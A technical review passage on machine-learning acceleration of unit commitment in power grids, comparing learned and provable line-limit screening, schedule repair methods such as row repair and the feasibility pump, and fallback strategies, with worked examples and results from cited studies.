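Researchers usually train a line classifier on solved cases, labeling each line by whether it was at its limit. This label is nearly right for dispatch alone, because removing a limit that the best schedule doesn't reach normally changes nothing. It is less reliable when the problem includes on/off decisions, because removing such a limit can then change the best schedule.

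Suppose demand in the three-generator system is 95 MW in all four hours. A can send only 90 MW over its line, so another unit has to run. The cheapest choice is B at its minimum of 30 MW, which leaves A at 65 MW and its line only 72% full. But without the line's limit, A would supply all 95 MW, overloading the line by 5 MW, and B would stay off. If the operator keeps those on/off decisions and restores the limit, 5 MW of demand goes unserved.

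*Data-Driven Screening of Network Constraints for Unit Commitment* (Pineda, Morales and Jiménez-Cordero, 2019) calls such a limit "quasi-active". It distinguishes quasi-active limits from redundant ones, which no allowed schedule could exceed, and from inactive ones, which a more expensive schedule could exceed but which don't affect the cheapest. An operator can safely drop a redundant or inactive limit, but not a quasi-active one.

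Their example has two generators, one customer and three lines. With 85 MW of demand, the best schedule runs the cheap generator at 65 MW and the expensive one at its minimum of 20 MW. The most important line carries 50.9 MW, below its limit of 60 MW, and the other two are also below their limits. If the operator drops all three limits, the solver runs only the cheap generator, which can deliver only 82.5 of the 85 MW without overloading a line.

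A classifier could correctly predict every line that reaches its limit and still cause failures. Pineda and colleagues tested this on a 73-bus system with 120 lines. They solved the full problem, kept only the limits of lines that had reached them, and solved it again. They then fixed the resulting on/off decisions and restored all the limits. Over 60 test days, the mismatch between supply and demand was 0.145% of total demand, compared with 3.39% when the on/off decisions were made without any line limits.

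A simple learned rule did better than this perfect knowledge of which lines are full. Pineda and colleagues find the past hours with the most similar net demand, giving more weight to the buses that most affect the line in question. They keep a line's limit if the line was full in any of those hours. The mismatch was 0.002% with 5 similar hours and zero to three decimal places with 50. The rule retains many quasi-active limits because a line with such a limit was often full in at least one similar hour.

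But however many neighbours the rule uses, it can't catch a limit that has been quasi-active in the past and never reached. Awadalla addresses this by changing the training labels. For each past case, the procedure starts with the limits that were reached, solves the problem with only those, and adds any limits that the new schedule violates until none remain. The classifier then learns to predict the whole set. On the 73-bus system, with a single neighbour and evenly distributed demand, 99.85% of cases passed the first check with these labels, compared with 88% with ordinary labels, which include only the limits that were reached. The improvement depends on using the full set. In one test on the 118-bus system, Awadalla kept only a random part of the set to limit its size, and fewer cases passed the first check than with ordinary labels.

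### Missed limits and spare limits

A line classifier's recall is the share of necessary limits that it keeps, and its precision is the share of kept limits that are necessary. Low precision leaves unnecessary limits in the problem, which add a little solving time but cannot make the schedule wrong, since they are all real limits. Low recall leaves out necessary limits, so the operator has to solve the problem again or, if nobody checks, runs a schedule that may overload a line.

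The best cut-off for a line is therefore usually far below 0.5. Suppose solving again takes 60 seconds and each spare limit adds 0.1 seconds. If a limit is necessary with probability $p$, dropping it costs $60p$ seconds on average and keeping it costs $0.1(1-p)$. Keeping it is better whenever

$$p > \frac{0.1}{60 + 0.1} \approx 0.17\%$$

This treats each line separately, which is only roughly right because one extra round can restore several missed limits.

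Even high recall can leave some schedules with violations. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi trained a neural network to choose line limits for a 118-bus dispatch problem, and it found 99.1% of the limits that were reached. An average case has about six such limits, so if misses were independent, about 5% of cases would lack at least one. In fact, 4.1% of the schedules had a violation before any repair. A version trained without labelled limits had similar recall (99.3%) but much lower precision (33%, compared with 93%). It kept about three times as many limits as necessary, but was still 195 times as fast as solving the full problem, compared with 241 times for the more precise version.

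Spare limits stop being cheap when there are thousands of them, which is the main weakness of methods that never miss a limit.

### Learned screening and provable screening

An operator can calculate whether a line could reach its capacity, rather than predict whether it will. For each line, the operator maximises the flow over all dispatches that meet demand, letting every generator produce anything from zero to its maximum. This is a linear program (LP), so it solves quickly. If the maximum flow is below the line's capacity, no schedule can overload the line in that direction, and the operator can drop the limit. A second LP checks the opposite direction.

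For A's 90 MW line and the original demand, this calculation removes the limit in hour 1, when customers use only 70 MW, and keeps it in hours 2 to 4. The limit isn't needed in hour 4, because the best schedule sends only 80 MW over the line. But the calculation ignores cost, so it also has to allow for more expensive schedules. Running A at 100 MW and C at 10 MW would meet demand for $2,600 instead of $2,500, and it would overload the line.

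*Cost-driven Screening of Network Constraints for the Unit Commitment Problem* (Porras, Pineda and colleagues, 2021) reduces this excess caution by capping total cost at a level estimated from past schedules. In its two-bus example, an expensive generator could fill a 100 MW line to a town that has its own cheap generator. With the cap, the expensive generator can send at most 40 MW, so the line's limit can be removed from the scheduling problem.

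They compared the methods on a 2,000-bus model of Texas with 6,412 line limits and 1,440 single-hour test cases. To judge each method, they fixed the on/off decisions from the reduced problem and solved the dispatch with every limit restored. "Infeasible" in the table means no such dispatch existed.

| Screening method | Limits kept | Infeasible cases | Cases with extra cost | Time, as share of full solve |
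|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 50 neighbours | 4.8% | 4 | 540 | 3.9% |
| Provable | 18.5% | 0 | 0 | 28.2% |
| Provable, with cost cap | 10.2% | 0 | 0 | 14.5% |

The learned method was about seven times as fast as provable screening, but in more than a third of the cases the resulting on/off decisions cost more than necessary. The average extra cost was only 0.022%. The four infeasible cases matter more, because operators would have had to change which units were running. The comparison leaves out the check-and-add loop, which would have caught any overload. The learned method might well have remained the fastest with the loop, since each of its solves took about an eighth as long as one with provable screening.

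Pineda and colleagues found that adding the loop to their learned rule took very little extra time. On the 73-bus system, with 50 neighbours, the total time rose from 29.1% to 29.6% of the time needed to solve the full problem. Starting the loop with no line limits took 70.4% of that time. Provable screening of each hour separately took longer than solving the full problem, because it required solving two extra linear programs for every line.

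A provable result also depends on its assumptions. To screen once for a whole season, an operator has to specify a range of demand, and the proof holds only within that range. The cost cap adds another assumption because it is based on past data. Porras and colleagues checked the effect of this by leaving the 1,440 hours with the highest demand out of the screening data and then testing on those hours. Provable screening without a cap still made no errors. Their most aggressive version, which combines the cap with demand patterns resembling past ones, made 22 cases infeasible and raised the cost of 55 others. When Awadalla deliberately set a similar cap 10% too low on a congested 500-bus system, 32 of 240 test cases became infeasible.

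### A line classifier without a check

In addition to their generator predictions, Ramesh and Li (2023) trained a network to identify critical lines. They labeled a line critical for each hour in which it carried more than 75% of its capacity. The inputs were the hourly demand at each bus and the reactance and capacity of each line. Layers that track the order of the hours improved the generator predictions but made the line predictions worse, because the same few lines stay critical for most of the day.

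They dropped a line's limit for the whole day if the predicted probability was below 0.5 in all 24 hours, and kept it for the whole day otherwise. Because all the hours must agree, this rule is more cautious than the cut-off suggests. The 75% label also provides some margin for quasi-active limits, though not always enough. In the 95 MW example, the line is 72% full, so the label would be 0 even though the limit is necessary.

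Across the four test systems and two ways of writing the flow equations, dropping limits saved between 10.5% and 30.8% of the solving time. The average was about 20%, half of what fixing generators saved. Doing both saved 55%. The gain from dropping limits is modest partly because the model has limits only for the intact network. A model with a separate set of limits for each line failure would have far more limits to drop.

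Ramesh and Li don't describe any check of the dropped lines after the solve. They conclude that the classifier removed only unnecessary limits because the average cost with and without them was the same, with a difference of 0.00% on every system. This is some evidence, since an overload usually makes a schedule cheaper (by 1.9% in the three-generator example), but lines could still have been overloaded. The average covers 270 test days, so an overload that saved 1% on one day would change it by less than 0.004%, which rounds to zero. The solver's allowed gap of 0.1% could also hide small savings. In the tests by Pineda and colleagues, the five-neighbour rule also had a cost difference of 0.00%, yet it left a mismatch between supply and demand.

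Calculating the flows for those 270 schedules would show whether any lines are overloaded, and would take very little time compared with solving them. The same study reports no infeasible days with its more accurate generator predictions, but that comparison only fixed generator decisions and kept all the line limits. For the combined method, it reports cost and time but not the number of overloads.

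### A fixed list of limits

Since the same bottlenecks recur, an operator might not need a prediction for each day and could instead use a fixed list of every limit that any past schedule reached. The nearest-neighbour rule gives the same list if it counts every past hour as a neighbour. On the 73-bus system of Pineda and colleagues, enforcing only the listed limits removed 94.2% of the line limits, caused no errors and took 33.9% of the full solving time. The learned rule took between 25.6% and 29.1%, so the list alone provided most of the time saved.

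Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi made a much larger comparison, using dispatch with N-1 security, where all the generators are available and there are no on/off decisions. They took their fixed list of limits from 10,000 solved cases with randomly varied demand and tested it on another 3,000. For the 118-bus network, the list contained only nine limits. The table compares it with three versions of their neural network, before any violated limits were added back. The precision of the fixed list is calculated from its length and the average number of limits reached.

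| Method, 118 buses | Cases with a violation | Recall | Precision | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on labels, cost and violations | 4.10% | 0.991 | 0.930 | 241 |
| Network trained on labels only | 2.73% | 0.994 | 0.988 | 243 |
| Network trained on cost and violations only | 3.20% | 0.993 | 0.329 | 195 |
| Fixed list | 0% | 1.000 | about 0.69 | 235 |

The fixed list was practically as fast as the neural network and required no learning. On a 500-bus grid, the full problem took about 173 seconds, the neural network's reduced problem 2.15 milliseconds (about 80,000 times as fast) and the fixed list's 2.22 milliseconds (about 78,000 times as fast). The neural network violated a constraint in 4.6% of cases, and the list in none. The check-and-add loop made the neural network's schedules valid too, but its remaining advantage was a fraction of a millisecond per solve.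 It would take an estimated 100 million solves to make up for the extra time spent preparing training data and training the network.

They explain the result by noting that a spare limit has no effect on cost. If the list includes every limit that today's best dispatch reaches, the reduced problem has the same best dispatch as the full one, and no classifier can improve on it. A classifier can only save the time spent on the spare limits, of which there were about three here. It also had little to predict, since the neural network chose only eight different sets of limits on the 118-bus network and six on the 500-bus one over 3,000 test cases.

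The argument holds only if the best dispatch is unique, because if two dispatches tied for the lowest cost, the solver might return one that violates a dropped limit. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi ensure uniqueness by adding a small quadratic term to the cost, which distorts costs by about 0.05%.

They then looked for conditions that would make the list long while each case needed only a small part of it. They varied demand more widely, required security against two simultaneous failures, tightened the emergency limits that apply after a failure, and measured 43 networks with up to about 10,000 buses. The median list had five limits. The longest had 279, but an average case on that network reached 161 of them, so a classifier would still have had fairly little to remove.

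The result only partly carries over to unit commitment. A list of limits that past schedules reached can omit a quasi-active limit, which may be necessary when the problem includes on/off decisions. The list also has to be built from enough cases. On the 500-bus network, the rarest limit on the list was reached in only two of the 10,000 training cases, so a list based on a few hundred cases could easily have missed it. Because the list can miss limits for either reason, the check-and-add loop is still necessary, but the fixed list gives it a good starting point and is a baseline that any line classifier ought to beat.

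### When lines are out of service

The fixed list is based on a network that doesn't change, but operators take lines and generators out of service for maintenance. When a line is out, its power flows through other lines and can push some of them to limits that never affected the schedule before.

Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi tested this on network configurations that each had one component out of service. They built a separate list of limits for each configuration and also combined the lists. They used conformal risk control to decide how many limits an operator would have to keep so that the probability of a new configuration reaching a limit outside the list was no higher than a chosen value.

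| | 118 buses | 500 buses | 2,000 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 221 | 150 | 120 |
| Limits on one configuration's list, average | 8.4 | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| Limits on the combined list | 57 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of data splits on which a 5% target was achievable | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| New configurations that reached a limit outside the list | 16.9% | 2.0% | 0% |

The last two rows come from repeatedly splitting the configurations at random into three groups, for building the list, calibration and testing. The final row applies when the operator keeps every limit reached in the group used to build the list.

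The list failed on the 118-bus network because different configurations often needed different limits. Each needed only about eight, but the combined list was still growing after 221 configurations. Of its 57 limits, 48 had never been reached in 15,000 cases with the intact network. No list built from past configurations could meet the 5% target, so the certificate was correctly withheld for this network. Even with a 10% target, only 3% of the splits yielded an acceptable list.

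On the 2,000-bus network, nearly every configuration reached the same eight limits, and the list passed certification at 5%. It could not have passed at 1%, because the lowest rate that about 40 calibration configurations can support is roughly 1/41, or 2.4%. The 120 configurations also included only generator outages, whereas most of the 118-bus configurations had a line out. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi therefore removed 101 lines from the 2,000-bus network one at a time, including those most likely to cause trouble. The combined list had ten limits, six of which were reached in at most five configurations each. Line outages thus had a similar effect to that on the small network, but much weaker. Across the other networks they measured, the danger seemed confined to those with fewer than about 200 buses.

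The certificate assumes that the next configuration resembles a random draw from the past ones. But maintenance schedules are not random, and a storm can take out several lines at once, a case none of these tests included. If operators know which outages are possible, they can instead screen the limits under each one. Porras and colleagues did this for single outages of 34 major lines in the Texas model. They dropped only the limits that their method classified as unnecessary in all 35 versions of the network, including the intact one. This still removed 79.5% of the limits, compared with 81.1% for the intact network alone, but they didn't test the resulting schedules.

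An outage affects the check as well as the prediction. The shares $\delta_{l,b}$ and $\Psi_{l,k}$ used to calculate flows depend on which lines are in service, so the operator has to recalculate them after every change to the network. If the check still uses the shares for the intact network after an outage, it can pass a schedule that overloads a line.

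## How can a faulty predicted schedule be repaired?

Repairing a predicted schedule means changing some of its on/off values until it satisfies the constraints it broke. Minimum up and down times apply to each generator separately, so a repair can handle one generator at a time and finish almost instantly. Demand, reserve and line limits are harder to repair because they involve all the generators together, and a change that restores supply in one hour can break a constraint in another.

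### Restoring each unit's own rules

The simplest repair takes one unit's row, meaning its on/off values over the whole schedule, and replaces it with the valid row that differs from it in the fewest hours. If $\hat u_{g,t}$ is the predicted value, the repair solves

$$\min_{u_g} \sum_t \big|u_{g,t} - \hat u_{g,t}\big| \quad \text{such that } u_g \text{ obeys the minimum up and down times of unit } g$$

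Each unit has almost 17 million possible rows in a 24-hour schedule. Dynamic programming avoids checking them all by working forward one hour at a time. At each hour, it records only the fewest changes needed to reach each state the unit could be in. The state includes how long the unit has been on or off, because that determines what it may do next.

Suppose the classifier predicts that generator B in the three-generator system is off in hour 1, on in hour 2, off in hour 3 and on in hour 4. Once B starts, it has to run for at least three hours. The table shows the fewest changes to the prediction needed to put B in each state.

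| State of B | Hour 1 (predicted off) | Hour 2 (predicted on) | Hour 3 (predicted off) | Hour 4 (predicted on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First hour on | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Second hour on | impossible | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Third hour on, or later | impossible | impossible | 2 | 1 |

For example, if hour 3 is B's second hour on, B must have started in hour 2. That start matches the prediction, but the prediction has B off in hour 3, so the entry is 1.

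The lowest number in the last column is 1, and it occurs twice. Tracing the two entries back gives two rows that obey B's rules, and each is one change away from the prediction. In one, B runs in hours 2 to 4, as in the best schedule. In the other, B starts in hour 4, so only A and C are available in hour 3, and supply is 10 MW short of demand. Unit repair doesn't take demand into account, so it could choose either row and doesn't guarantee enough supply.

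Weighting each change by the classifier's confidence in the value it overturns can break such ties, and the same dynamic program still works. If the classifier gave B a probability of being on of 0.93 in hour 2 and 0.45 in hour 3, the repair would correctly turn B on in hour 3. But with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, it would turn B off in hour 2 and leave customers 10 MW short in hour 3.

### A large test of row repair

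*Confidence-Aware Graph Neural Networks for Learning Reliability Assessment Commitments* (Park, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses this repair in a system called RACLearn. RACLearn speeds up a variant of unit commitment that MISO runs after the day-ahead market to make sure enough units will be running. One version of the problem covers the next day, and another, run every 15 minutes, covers the next three hours. Units that earlier runs have committed must stay on, which settles more than 80% of the on/off values in advance, and RACLearn predicts the rest.

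RACLearn uses a graph neural network, whose layers pass information between neighbouring buses, to predict both the commitments and which line limits will matter. The tests combined MISO's formulation with the French transmission network, which has 6,708 buses, 8,965 lines and 1,890 generators. Park and colleagues trained a separate neural network on each month's cases and tested it on the following month's.

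RACLearn measures confidence with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen nodes of a neural network. Researchers normally use dropout only during training, but RACLearn keeps it on afterwards in one layer and predicts each case several times. The more the results vary, the lower the confidence, which RACLearn defines as one divided by their standard deviation. It then ranks the predictions and fixes a chosen share of them, starting with the most confident. The day-ahead predictions were 98.1% accurate overall and about 99.8% accurate among the most confident. This ranking picked out correct predictions better than one based on the predicted probabilities.

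The day-ahead results were:

| Share of predictions fixed | Feasible without repair | Mean extra cost without repair | Feasible with repair | Mean extra cost with repair | Speed-up with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 0.01% | 100% | 0.01% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.02% | 100% | 0.02% | 2.7 |
| 70% | 100% | 0.06% | 100% | 0.06% | 2.8 |
| 90% | 89.61% | 0.07% | 100% | 0.16% | 3.3 |
| 100% | 31.17% | 0.12% | 100% | 0.77% | 4.1 |

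In the three-hour version, 84.51% of cases were feasible without repair when RACLearn fixed every prediction. Repair made all cases feasible, at an average extra cost of 0.09%. Extra cost is measured relative to the schedule that the solver found without predictions, and only for feasible cases. The repair takes very little time. Much of the speed-up comes from the line predictions, which halved the solving time on their own.

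The repair doesn't change valid rows, so the rise from 0.12% to 0.77% in the last line of the table comes from the 69% of cases that it changed. Those cases must have cost roughly 1% to 1.5% more than the baseline on average. The averages are geometric means, which give little weight to extreme values, so a few cases may have cost far more. Park and colleagues don't report the worst case or the amount of unserved demand.

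They do prove that the method always returns a feasible schedule, in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof has three steps:

1. Row repair makes every unit's on/off values obey its minimum up and down times.
2. If each running unit then produces its minimum output and holds no reserve, it also satisfies its output and ramping limits.
3. The resulting total may not match demand, provide enough reserve or respect the line limits, but all of these constraints are soft in MISO's formulation.

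The theorem therefore assumes soft system constraints. The row in which B starts in hour 4 satisfies the theorem, even though it leaves 10 MW unserved in hour 3. The second step also assumes that no unit begins the first hour with output too high for it to shut down when its repaired row requires.

For an operator using this formulation, the penalty cost in the repaired schedule is therefore the number to check. In these tests, fixing 70% of the predictions required no repair and was 2.8 times as fast as the baseline. Fixing all of them raised the speed-up only to 4.1 times, and more than two-thirds of the cases then needed repair.

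### The same repair when supply is a hard constraint

Ramesh and Li's feasibility layer restores the same rules by solving the same minimisation, with a small MILP for each unit instead of dynamic programming. But their scheduling model has no load shedding, so a shortage makes the problem infeasible and is visible in the results.

They also fix fewer of the repaired values. They fix a value only if the classifier was at least 90% confident in it and the layer left it unchanged. The rest stay free, and the solver receives the repaired values as a warm start. If the classifier predicts with at least 95% confidence that a unit is on all day or off all day, the unit skips the layer because its schedule already satisfies the rules.

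Ramesh and Li tested this method with two classifiers on 300 cases for each of five systems. Up to 32 of the 300 reduced problems were infeasible without the layer, but none were once it was added. The method was on average about 3.5 times as fast as solving the full problem, and it changed costs by less than 0.1%.

They then tried another 100 cases per system in which demand varied more than in the training data. Total demand varied by up to 25% instead of 10%, and demand at each bus by a further 10% instead of 4%. The table shows how many of each system's 100 cases were infeasible.

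| Test system | Logistic regression, no layer | Logistic regression, with layer | Neural network, no layer | Neural network, with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 buses | 40 | 14 | 59 | 28 |
| 73 buses | 95 | 54 | 100 | 74 |
| 118 buses | 63 | 27 | 78 | 18 |
| 500 buses | 82 | 36 | 100 | 67 |
| 2,383 buses | 37 | 9 | 45 | 16 |

The layer prevented about half of the failures, but between 9 and 74 cases per system remained infeasible. The values it fixes always agree with a valid row for each unit, so minimum up and down times can't explain these failures. The likely causes are too little capacity or reserve, ramping limits, and overloaded lines. Some cases may have been infeasible even with nothing fixed, and Ramesh and Li don't say whether they checked. Even so, the perfect score on the first 300 cases depended on demand staying close to the training data.

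Leaving the changed values free may not give the solver a choice, because the hours around them can still be fixed. Suppose the classifier is confident in all four values for B and the layer changes hour 2 from on to off. Hour 2 is then free, but hour 3 is still fixed off. If B started in hour 2, it would have to run in hour 3 as well, so the solver has to keep B off in hour 2 and the shortage remains. If the layer instead changes hour 3 to on, the solver has to keep B on in that hour, because B is fixed on in hours 2 and 4 and can't stop in between.

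Yang and colleagues noticed the same problem in their method, which frees the least confident values after a repair. Hours that a repair switches on only to complete a minimum run usually have low confidence, so the method frees them even though the solver can't change them. They therefore give every hour in a continuous run the highest confidence found in that run, so that the solver works on values it can change.

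### Restoring supply

A supply repair has to consider all the units together. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi use a simple one in the unit commitment half of their study. A neural network predicts each hour's commitments from that hour's demand. If the predicted units can't serve an hour's demand within the N-1 limits, the repair turns on the cheapest spare units until they can. The remaining problem is each hour's dispatch, which is an LP.

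In the three-generator system, suppose A is on all day, C is off all day and row repair has left B on only in hour 4. The schedule is then 30 MW short in hour 2 and 50 MW short in hour 3. B is the cheapest spare unit in those hours. Turning it on covers both shortages and, in this case, gives the best schedule.

Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi tested their method on 24-hour schedules for two networks. They compared it with trying past schedules and with using one fixed schedule every day.

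| | 118 buses | 500 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Test days | 43 | 30 |
| Days infeasible with bare predictions | 95% | 100% |
| Days infeasible after repair | 0 | 0 |
| Extra cost after repair | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| Time for prediction, repair and dispatch | 60 ms | 1.07 s |
| Time for the full problem | 9.6 s | 17.3 s |
| Days infeasible with 50 past schedules | 3 | 5 |
| Extra cost with past schedules, feasible days only | 0.23% | 1.36% |
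| Time with past schedules, tried in parallel | 6 ms | 51 ms |
| Extra cost of the best fixed schedule | 8.6% | 10.1% |

The repair made a large difference with few changes, adding an average of 7.4 commitments a day on the 118-bus network. The extra costs are less certain than they look because the solver's schedules used for comparison had an optimality gap of up to 5%.

No failures remain after repair mostly because the model lets every running unit produce anything from zero to its maximum. Turning on another unit therefore never rules out a dispatch, and any day that can be served at all can be served with every unit on. A repair that keeps adding units must eventually succeed, so the tests mainly show how much the added units cost.

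Because real generators have minimum outputs, adding units can cause a surplus. Suppose demand in hour 4 is 70 MW instead of 110 MW. If the repair turns B on in hours 2 and 3 to prevent a shortage, B's minimum up time keeps it on in hour 4, when A and B together produce at least 80 MW. The solution is to switch A off in hour 4 and run B at 60 MW and C at 10 MW. A repair that can only add units cannot produce this schedule. It would also work poorly on windy days with low demand, when predictions for the Irish system tended to fail.

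The fixed schedule in the last row of the table shows why commitments are worth predicting. Unlike an unnecessary line limit, an unnecessary generator costs money for every hour it runs. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi started with every unit used on any training day, then removed units as long as every training day remained feasible and total cost fell. The result still cost 8.6% to 10.1% more than the solver's schedules, and it failed on two of the 30 test days for the 500-bus network. In a test with single hours on the 118-bus network, the extra cost of a fixed schedule rose from 3.7% to 6.9% when they doubled the hourly cost of keeping a unit on.

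### Using a past schedule instead

An operator can avoid repairing a prediction by reusing a complete schedule from the past. Pineda and Morales (2021) proposed this in *Is learning for the unit commitment problem a low-hanging fruit?* as a simple baseline for more complicated methods to beat. The method tries the schedules from the 50 past cases with the most similar demand, solves the dispatch problem for each in parallel and keeps the cheapest feasible result. Past schedules need no row repair, provided the units start the day in a compatible state.

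Pineda and Morales tested it on nine European systems with 1,888 to 6,515 buses. Each system had 500 cases, and for each case the other 499 served as historical data.

| | Four largest systems | Five smaller systems |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where all 50 schedules failed, per system | 0 | 1 to 13 |
| Average extra cost | about 0% | 0.02% to 0.13% |
| Highest extra cost | 0.05% | 0.81% |
| Average speed-up | 41 to 172 | 117 to 216 |

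On the largest systems, the method found slightly cheaper schedules than the solver on average, which is possible because the solver stopped at an optimality gap of 0.01%. The speed-ups assume enough processors to solve all 50 dispatch problems at once. The tests also left out reserves and N-1 security, which would have made it harder for an old schedule to fit a new day.

The method fails when no past schedule can serve the new day. If demand in the three-generator system had never exceeded 100 MW, generator A would have run alone on every past day, and none of those schedules could serve a peak of 150 MW. In Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi's tests, the method failed for this reason on three of 43 days for the 118-bus network and five of 30 for the 500-bus network. Raising the number of past schedules from 25 to 50, or even using every training day, did not fix any of these failures. Supply repair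 fixed them because it can create combinations of units that have never run together.

On days when a past schedule worked, reusing it was at least ten times as fast as predicting a schedule and repairing it. The reused schedules were also cheaper on the 118-bus network, but more expensive on the 500-bus one. The comparison is probably biased towards past schedules, because the artificial demand data contained only eight daily shapes. A sensible combination would be to try past schedules first and repair the best one only if they all fail, but neither study tested this.

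Allowing load shedding hides these failures, as it probably did when Fritz and colleagues reused past schedules on the Irish system. If no past schedule suits a particular day, the result is then a very expensive schedule instead of a visible failure.

### Searching for a nearby feasible schedule

The feasibility pump is a general method for finding a feasible solution to a MILP, and it handles unit rules and supply together. It alternates between a schedule that has whole-number on/off values but may break constraints and one that satisfies the constraints but may have fractional values.

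1. Start with a whole-number schedule, such as the prediction.
2. Allow fractional on/off values, and find the schedule closest to the whole-number one that satisfies all the other constraints. This is an LP.
3. If all the on/off values in the result are whole numbers, the schedule is feasible and the search stops.
4. Otherwise, round the values and go back to step 2. If the rounding gives a schedule that has come up before, flip some values at random first.

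Suppose the prediction has A on all day, C off all day, and B off, on, off and on in hours 1 to 4. In hour 3, demand is 50 MW more than A can produce. If B covers the whole shortfall, its on/off value must be at least 50/60, or about 0.83. Because of the minimum up time, B's value in hour 2 also can't be higher than in hour 3. The closest schedules in step 2 therefore give B the same value in both hours, somewhere between 0.83 and 1. Rounding turns B on in hours 2 to 4, which is the best schedule, and the next LP confirms that it is feasible. The pump can't end on the row that starts B in hour 4, because every LP includes demand as a constraint.

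The pump may succeed on a small example but fail on a larger one, because it can keep returning to the same schedules without finding a feasible one. Gómez, Göttlich and colleagues (2026), in *Relax-and-round strategies for solving the unit commitment problem*, tested it on a harder version of unit commitment that uses the full alternating-current equations instead of a linear approximation. Each search started from a rounded fractional solution rather than a learned prediction. With ordinary rounding at 0.5, the pump found a feasible schedule in at most one run out of ten on both a 6-bus and a 118-bus system.

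Gómez and colleagues traced part of the problem to fractional on/off values, which can be low even for units the schedule needs. Suppose a generator has a minimum output of 100 MW and a maximum of 300 MW. If the fractional solution runs it at 100 MW, its on/off value can be as low as 100/300, or 0.33, and ordinary rounding then switches it off. They multiply the value by the ratio of maximum to minimum output, which in this case gives 1 and keeps the unit on. They also developed a rounding rule that works through the hours in order, keeps each unit on or off for as long as its operating rules require, and stops adding units once supply is sufficient.

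With both changes, the pump succeeded in every run on the 6-bus system, within about five seconds. On the 118-bus system, it found no feasible schedule when it flipped 10% of the values after getting stuck, but it succeeded in 30% of runs when it flipped 25% and in every run when it flipped them all. Successful searches took between 26 minutes and about four hours. Used once, without the pump, the new rounding rule gave a feasible schedule for the 118-bus system in nearly all of its tests, mostly in under four minutes. The linear model that most operators use is easier, so these success rates indicate little about how often the pump would fail there. They do show that the pump's success can depend heavily on the rounding.

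Yang and colleagues use the name "feasibility pump" for a stricter method. They use a solver to find the whole-number schedule that differs least from the prediction and satisfies every constraint, including demand and reserve. This is row repair for all the units at once. It will succeed if the original problem has a feasible schedule and the solver has enough time. But the repair problem is an MILP with as many on/off variables as the original, so its solving time is hard to predict. To save time, they stop the solver at the first feasible schedule, which may not be the closest to the prediction.

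They therefore try a set of quick repair rules first and use the stricter method only if these fail. The quick rules took less time and gave cheaper schedules on every system they tested, from 60 to 1,080 units. The schedules may be cheaper partly because the stricter method counts changes and ignores cost, so turning on an expensive unit ranks the same as turning on a cheap one if each takes one change. Like supply repair, the quick rules can fail by turning on too many units.

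### Predictions that the solver can overrule

Another approach avoids the need for repair by never making the prediction binding. In *Feasibility-guaranteed machine learning unit commitment*, Venkatesh, Shekeew and Ma (2025) add predictions to the full problem as fuzzy constraints. A schedule can satisfy a fuzzy constraint to some degree between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary constraint is either satisfied or broken. The researchers tried one version with a separate fuzzy constraint for every on/off decision and another with a single fuzzy constraint per hour covering all the units.

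Because these constraints aren't binding, they don't rule out any schedule, so the new problem has a feasible schedule whenever the original does, however bad the predictions are. Unlike the RACLearn theorem, this guarantee doesn't depend on soft demand or reserve constraints. In tests on a 118-bus system and the 2,383-bus Polish system, every case was feasible, including cases unlike the training data. Solving times fell by 92% and 89%.

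The guarantee covers feasibility but not cost. Predictions can guide the solver only if schedules are penalized for differing from them. A simple penalty is a fixed charge added to the objective for each value that differs from the prediction. Suppose the classifier predicts C instead of B in hour 2 of the three-generator example and gets everything else right. Following the prediction costs $11,200. The best schedule costs $10,300 but differs from the prediction in two values, so the solver will return it only if the charge is below $450 per value. A much lower charge would give the solver little guidance.

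This kind of charge does protect against the worst errors. If the classifier wrongly predicts that B is off in hour 3, following that prediction leaves 10 MW unserved, which costs $100,000 at MISO's price, so a charge of $1,000 per value would not stop the solver from turning B on. The solver is most likely to accept a wrong prediction when the error adds little to the schedule's cost.

The full problem also keeps all of its on/off variables, so it may still solve slowly when the predictions are poor. The optimality gap that the solver reports covers cost and charges together. To judge how far a schedule is from the lowest cost, an operator has to subtract the charges and compare the remaining cost with a lower bound for the original problem.

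## What does it cost to drop the predictions and solve again?

When fixed predictions leave the solver without a usable schedule, the operator needs to release some or all of the fixed values and solve again. The total time is then the time spent on the failed attempt plus the time for the next one, so a method that usually finishes in a second can sometimes take longer than solving the full problem would have.

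The table lists the main fallbacks, from the mildest to the most drastic, followed by the option of running both solves at once.

| Fallback | Finds a feasible schedule whenever one exists? | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Release the fixed values that conflict | Yes, if repeated until no conflict remains | Proven infeasibility |
| Let the solver change a limited number of fixed values | Only if that many changes are enough | Proven infeasibility or a poor gap |
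| Use the predictions only as a warm start | Yes, given enough time | Proven infeasibility, a time limit or a poor gap |
| Solve the full problem from nothing | Yes, given enough time | The same, or an unusable warm start |
| Run the reduced and full problems in parallel | Yes, given enough time | None, since both start at once |

Proven infeasibility is the clearest reason to drop the predictions and solve again, but some schedules are feasible and still very expensive. When Pramita and O'Sullivan used a loose confidence threshold to fix decisions predicted by one learned policy, the schedules cost 13.5% more than the best known ones on average, and 191% more in the worst case. To catch such schedules, an operator can check for unserved demand or compare the cost with the lower bound from solving the full problem with fractional on/off values allowed.

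### Releasing the values that conflict

Every infeasible problem contains a minimal conflict, which is a set of constraints that cannot all hold but could if any one were removed. Commercial solvers can search for such a set. Each fixed value acts as a constraint, so the predictions to suspect are those whose fixed values appear in the set.

When fixed values conflict, it is safer to release all of them than only enough to make the problem feasible. Suppose the operator of the three-generator system allows load shedding and again fixes B on in hour 2, off in hour 3 and on in hour 4. The values for hours 2 and 3 conflict with B's minimum up time, but the value for hour 4 does not. If the operator releases both conflicting values, the solver finds the best schedule, which costs $10,300. Releasing only the value for hour 2 also makes the problem feasible, but B then stays off in hour 3, and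 the schedule costs $112,100 at MISO's price for unserved demand.

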